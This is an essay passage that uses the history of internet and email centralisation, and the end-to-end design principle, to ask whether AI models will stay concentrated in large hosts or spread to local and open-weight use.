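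*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) turned this way of working into a general principle. Its main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network's operator makes sure that every packet arrives intact, the first computer's disk may misread the file or the second computer may crash while saving it, so the program that receives the file has to check it anyway. It can do this with a checksum, a short number calculated from every byte, and copy the file again if the checksum at the far end doesn't match the original. With that check in place, the operator's work makes the copying somewhat faster but doesn't make the result more accurate.

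Programmers at MIT learned this by accident. Their network checked packets on each hop between machines, so they assumed their files were safe. But one machine swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while it held the data between hops, and gradually corrupted the source code of an operating system. The owners had to check their files by hand against old printouts.

The principle has limits. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 300 packets arrives complete about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so it is worthwhile for the network to repair some losses itself.

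This engineering argument had a political effect. When a network leaves most functions to the computers at its edges, its operator doesn't need to know what those computers are doing, so people can invent new uses for the network without asking the operator to support them. *Designed for Change* (2009) agrees that practically anyone could write an internet program and release it to the world at minimal expense, though it objects to crediting a single design decision for this. An operator could still disconnect a customer or drop everything sent to a certain address. But it couldn't block a service by removing it from a list of approved services, because it had no such list, and once programs encrypted their messages, it couldn't read them either.

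The end-to-end principle limits companies that carry data much more than companies that run servers. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, point out that the 1984 paper divides a system into the network and "the rest", and gives no advice on how to arrange the rest. The rest includes mail servers, websites and the data centre behind ChatGPT. Encryption keeps a user's internet provider from reading what she asks ChatGPT, but OpenAI, at the other end, can read all of it. Clark and Blumenthal suggest treating people, not computers, as the ends. A hosted model is then an intermediary that the user has to trust, which is closer to what critics of AI hosts mean. This is a reasonable extension of the principle, but the original argument about file copying doesn't establish it.

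### How control concentrated anyway

An open network also carries spam. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2000), Clark and Blumenthal warned that the demands of a commercial, consumer internet might compromise the end-to-end design. This happened with email, because it makes sense to filter mail at a server along the way when people don't trust whoever is writing to them. A server that handles mail for many people can detect that the same message is going to all of them, and it can stop a virus before it reaches an unprotected computer.

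The rules of email still let anyone run a server. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a December 2023 essay for engineers who write internet standards, Nottingham explains why few people do. Measures against spam have become so complicated that paying a specialist is easier. Large providers also make their own rules about which mail is unwanted, and if one rejects a small server's messages, the owner has little recourse.

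*An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024) cites a study of popular web domains between 2017 and 2021, in which Google handled the mail of 28.5% and Microsoft that of 10.8%. Suppose somebody with her own server writes to ten of these organisations, picked at random. The chance that neither company receives any of her messages is

(1 − 0.285 − 0.108)¹⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

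People also chose the big services because they were easier. *endgame for the open web* (2026) compares them to fast food, which outsells cookbooks though no one is forced to eat it. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, learned to make web pages in the 1990s by copying the code of pages he liked. He recalls in Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* that good-looking pages eventually required expertise, while Facebook offered a box to type in and a bigger audience.

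Once most people were on Facebook, others had to join to reach them. This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it. People could leave, but they couldn't take their friends with them. Nottingham adds that big websites secured legal bans on connecting to them without permission, which made leaving even harder. Open protocols didn't prevent this. Jabber's protocol, now called XMPP, lets users of different chat services talk to each other, but many of the largest services that adopted it refused to connect to the rest.

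Advertising made large audiences more valuable. A company that sells advertisements can give its service away, and advertisers will pay more if it reaches more people and knows more about them. Competition authorities allowed Google to buy the advertising company DoubleClick. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, argue that regulators failed here because they took too narrow a view of market power. They count more than 6,000 companies that Google has bought, supported or invested in. If they are right, regulators could have prevented some of the concentration.

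### What standards can do

Nottingham thinks open technical standards are necessary to keep control from concentrating, but aren't enough. Companies can ignore a standard, and a standard can't stop everybody from choosing the same provider. Decentralising one part of a system often moves control to another part, much as running models at home has made llama.cpp and Hugging Face more important.

A similar concentration may already be happening with AI agents. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed and gave to an independent foundation, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools such as databases. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 public servers that use it. Only 76 responded, and 65 of those were on Cloudflare's network. The sample exaggerates the concentration, because 56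 of the 76 came from a commercial directory that hosts all its own servers, but at least nine of the other 20 were also on Cloudflare.

Nottingham advises standards bodies to make switching easy, encrypt traffic so that carriers can't interfere with it, and write standards for the features that companies use to keep customers. Legislators can then require companies to adopt those standards. For AI, an obvious candidate is a common format for stored conversations and memory. If that format halved the law firm's $60,000 switching cost, it would also halve the possible overcharge, from $20,000 to $10,000 a year.

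He also accepts that central control can be useful, for instance when a community wants its posts moderated. He worries most about central parties that nobody can hold to account or replace. Companies that host AI models are easier to replace than to hold to account, since a customer can switch from Claude to ChatGPT but usually has to take the company's word for what happens on its servers.

### People who don't want a server

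Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal, has a simpler explanation for the concentration. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), he argues that people, including programmers, don't want to run their own servers and never will. He adds that a company can improve its service faster than many parties can agree to change a shared protocol. Email was still unencrypted after more than thirty years, while WhatsApp went from no encryption to full encryption in one year.

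Marlinspike was writing about web3, a movement to build online services on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. To try it out, he made an NFT, a token on the ledger that points to a picture. OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs, removed it without explanation. The NFT then disappeared from the wallet app on his phone, even though it was still on the ledger, because the app got its list of tokens from OpenSea. He sees the same problem in email, where running his own server gains him little because the people he exchanges messages with use Gmail.

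*Unpacking Moxie's "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will"* agrees that getting non-technical people to run a server at home is very hard, but points out that it is already happening in some ways. A local model is also less work to run than a mail server, because it doesn't have to stay on all night, accept connections from strangers or get mail past Google's spam filter. In daily use it is more like a word processor, so Marlinspike's premise is weaker for AI than for email, though it still applies to models too big for a laptop.

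He advised accepting that companies will run the servers, and using cryptography so that people don't have to trust those companies. He has since applied this approach to AI. Gülen (2026), in *Signal co-founder launches privacy-focused AI service Confer*, describes a hosted chatbot that, like Maple, runs in sealed hardware. The user's device creates and stores the encryption key, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*.

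Marlinspike also wanted software to become easier to write, but in 2022 he saw it getting harder. Coding agents have since made it easier. Masnick had one build a video-conferencing system on a Saturday while he spent most of the day putting up a fence, and he has used the system for staff meetings.

### Testing the comparison

Taking part in the early web cost little, because a person with a computer and a modem could put up a page on GeoCities, which hosted websites for free. Somebody who already owns a good laptop can run a small model just as cheaply, but the largest open models cost far more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs three Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. Haldar, who made the case against local models, priced that machine at $8,549, so three would cost more than $25,000.

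AI and email differ far more in how much work a computer does for each use. To write a 300-word reply, a computer running a 13.5 GB model has to read the whole model about 400 times, or 5.4 trillion bytes. A mail server handles about 2,000 bytes to pass on the same 300 words, plus whatever its spam filter needs. Sharing a machine therefore saves much more with AI. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found that data-centre chips got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy from each unit of energy when they answered 64 requests together instead of one at a time. Email became concentrated without any such advantage, so on cost alone, AI should become more concentrated than email.

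The best reason to expect AI to turn out differently from email and social media is that network effects are weaker for AI models. A person who runs Qwen on her laptop gets the same answers whether she is its only user or one of ten million. Google can't make her model useless by refusing to deal with it, and she can switch to another model without persuading her friends to follow. This argument has limits, because a host can use data from its many customers to improve its models, and a shopping agent is useless if Amazon blocks it.

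The internet's core technology was also much easier to build than AI models are. DARPA paid three teams to write TCP, and within about a year they had three versions that worked together. Six programmers wrote Gopher in three weeks. Anyone who disliked an existing program could read the protocol's rules and write another, but few of the people who run open models could train a better one.

Government money helped keep the internet open, because DARPA paid for the research and for adding TCP/IP to Unix, an operating system many researchers used. That history supports Raffel's call for public funding of open models.

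Counting suppliers can also hide dependence on one country. *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (2024) finds that websites in former Soviet states are spread comparatively widely across hosting companies, yet depend heavily on Russian ones. Open-weight models have a similar weakness, because most of the best ones come from China.

The comparison with the internet is weakest on the harm one user can do. The internet survived spam largely because people could filter it where it arrived, without controlling the sender's computer. Filtering can also be used against AI-written scams and partly against hacking, but not against a pandemic virus made with AI. The history also suggests that misuse strengthens big providers. Spam pushed people towards companies that could monitor many users' mail at once, and companies that host AI models have a similar advantage because they can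 look for attackers across many accounts.

### Mainframes and personal computers

Some advocates of local AI prefer to compare it with the personal computer. In the 1960s and 1970s, people shared central mainframe computers, often through a screen and keyboard that did no computing of their own. By the 1980s they had computers on their desks. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) expects a similar shift in AI, in which companies still train the main models but people's devices adapt them to their owners. Ahn thinks the variety among these adapted models would make society more resilient. If every investment firm relied on the same central model, one blind spot could lead them all to make the same mistake.

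The early internet belonged partly to the mainframe era. Leiner and colleagues say a major reason for building it was to let people use expensive shared computers remotely, which is roughly how people use a hosted model today. When desktop computers appeared, some engineers thought TCP was too big to run on them, but David Clark's group at MIT wrote a compact version for the IBM PC.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that personal computers didn't have to outperform mainframes to replace them. They only had to do what people needed on the power available at a desk. To see how close AI is to that point, the researchers gave about a million questions to models that can run on local hardware. The best such model handled 23.2% of them successfully in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3 times over those two years, which means it doubled about every

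24 ÷ log₂ 5.3 ≈ 10 months.

Computing in general took about 18 months to double its efficiency between 1946 and 2009.

The upward trend is more convincing than the exact figure of 71.3%, which probably makes local models look better than they are. It comes from gpt-oss-120b on an Apple machine with 128 GB of memory, far more than most people have. Every task was a single question, while many people now give agents long jobs. For ordinary chat, a local answer counted as a success if an AI judge rated it at least as good as an answer from another open model, rather than one from the best closed model.

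Stratechery's *Thin Is In* draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In the 1990s Sun Microsystems promoted a cheap "network computer" that got its programs from a server, but PC prices fell so fast that few people saw a reason to buy one. Laptop and phone prices are now rising because AI data centres are buying so much memory. A hosted chatbot also gives the same answer on the cheapest phone as on an expensive computer. The shortage may pass if memory makers build more factories, but Stratechery warns that by then people may have built their working habits around hosted AI.

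Hosts will have good reason to encourage those habits. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) reports that five big technology companies have committed more than $290 billion a year to AI data centres. It argues that much of this spending is avoidable because answering questions doesn't require the same hardware as training. But a company that has already paid for the machines will still want to keep them busy, and can cut its prices to do so.

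The personal computer is also a poor precedent for control. It put computing on people's desks, but most PCs ran Windows, which only Microsoft could change. An open-weight model gives its owner more freedom than Windows did, so the comparison is a better guide to where people will run AI than to who will control it.

### Two readings of the direction

Masnick believes AI is reversing the history of social media, which began decentralised before big companies captured it. In March 2026 he wrote on Techdirt that "AI is starting captured and getting more open over time." He anticipates the objection that using OpenAI to escape Meta is "just switching landlords", and replies that people can build much of what they want without OpenAI, because models on their own machines are only six months to a year behind and already good enough.

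Haldar thinks the trend is instead towards centralisation. He points out that water and the web centralised as electricity did, and he expects local models to remain a hobby, like building hot rods. He also compares a model to a jet engine, which is an important part of an airliner but only a small part of what passengers pay for. That comparison supports Masnick's argument a little, since an airline that can buy equivalent engines from several makers doesn't have to depend on any one of them.

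Masnick looks at who can get a good model, and Haldar looks at where most people will run one. Both could be right if most people use hosts that compete to offer the same open models. A small host of an open model wouldn't face the small mail server's problem, because its customers don't need anything from Google. The internet's history therefore supports open weights and easy switching better than it supports every home running its own model.

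Masnick's reading has a weakness. Email stays open even if nobody improves it, but open models fall behind within months if companies stop publishing new ones. His case would be stronger if the best open models stayed about four months behind, developers in more countries published them, and memory became cheap enough for an ordinary laptop to run last year's best model. A gap of more than a year, or several more years of expensive memory, would favour Haldar.

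Figures on where people send their requests would be better evidence than test scores, because email's users moved to Google and Microsoft even though its rules stayed open. How shops, banks and government offices treat AI agents also matters. If they accept only agents from a few approved hosts, a person with her own model will again depend on big companies to reach everyone else, and AI will have lost its main advantage over email.
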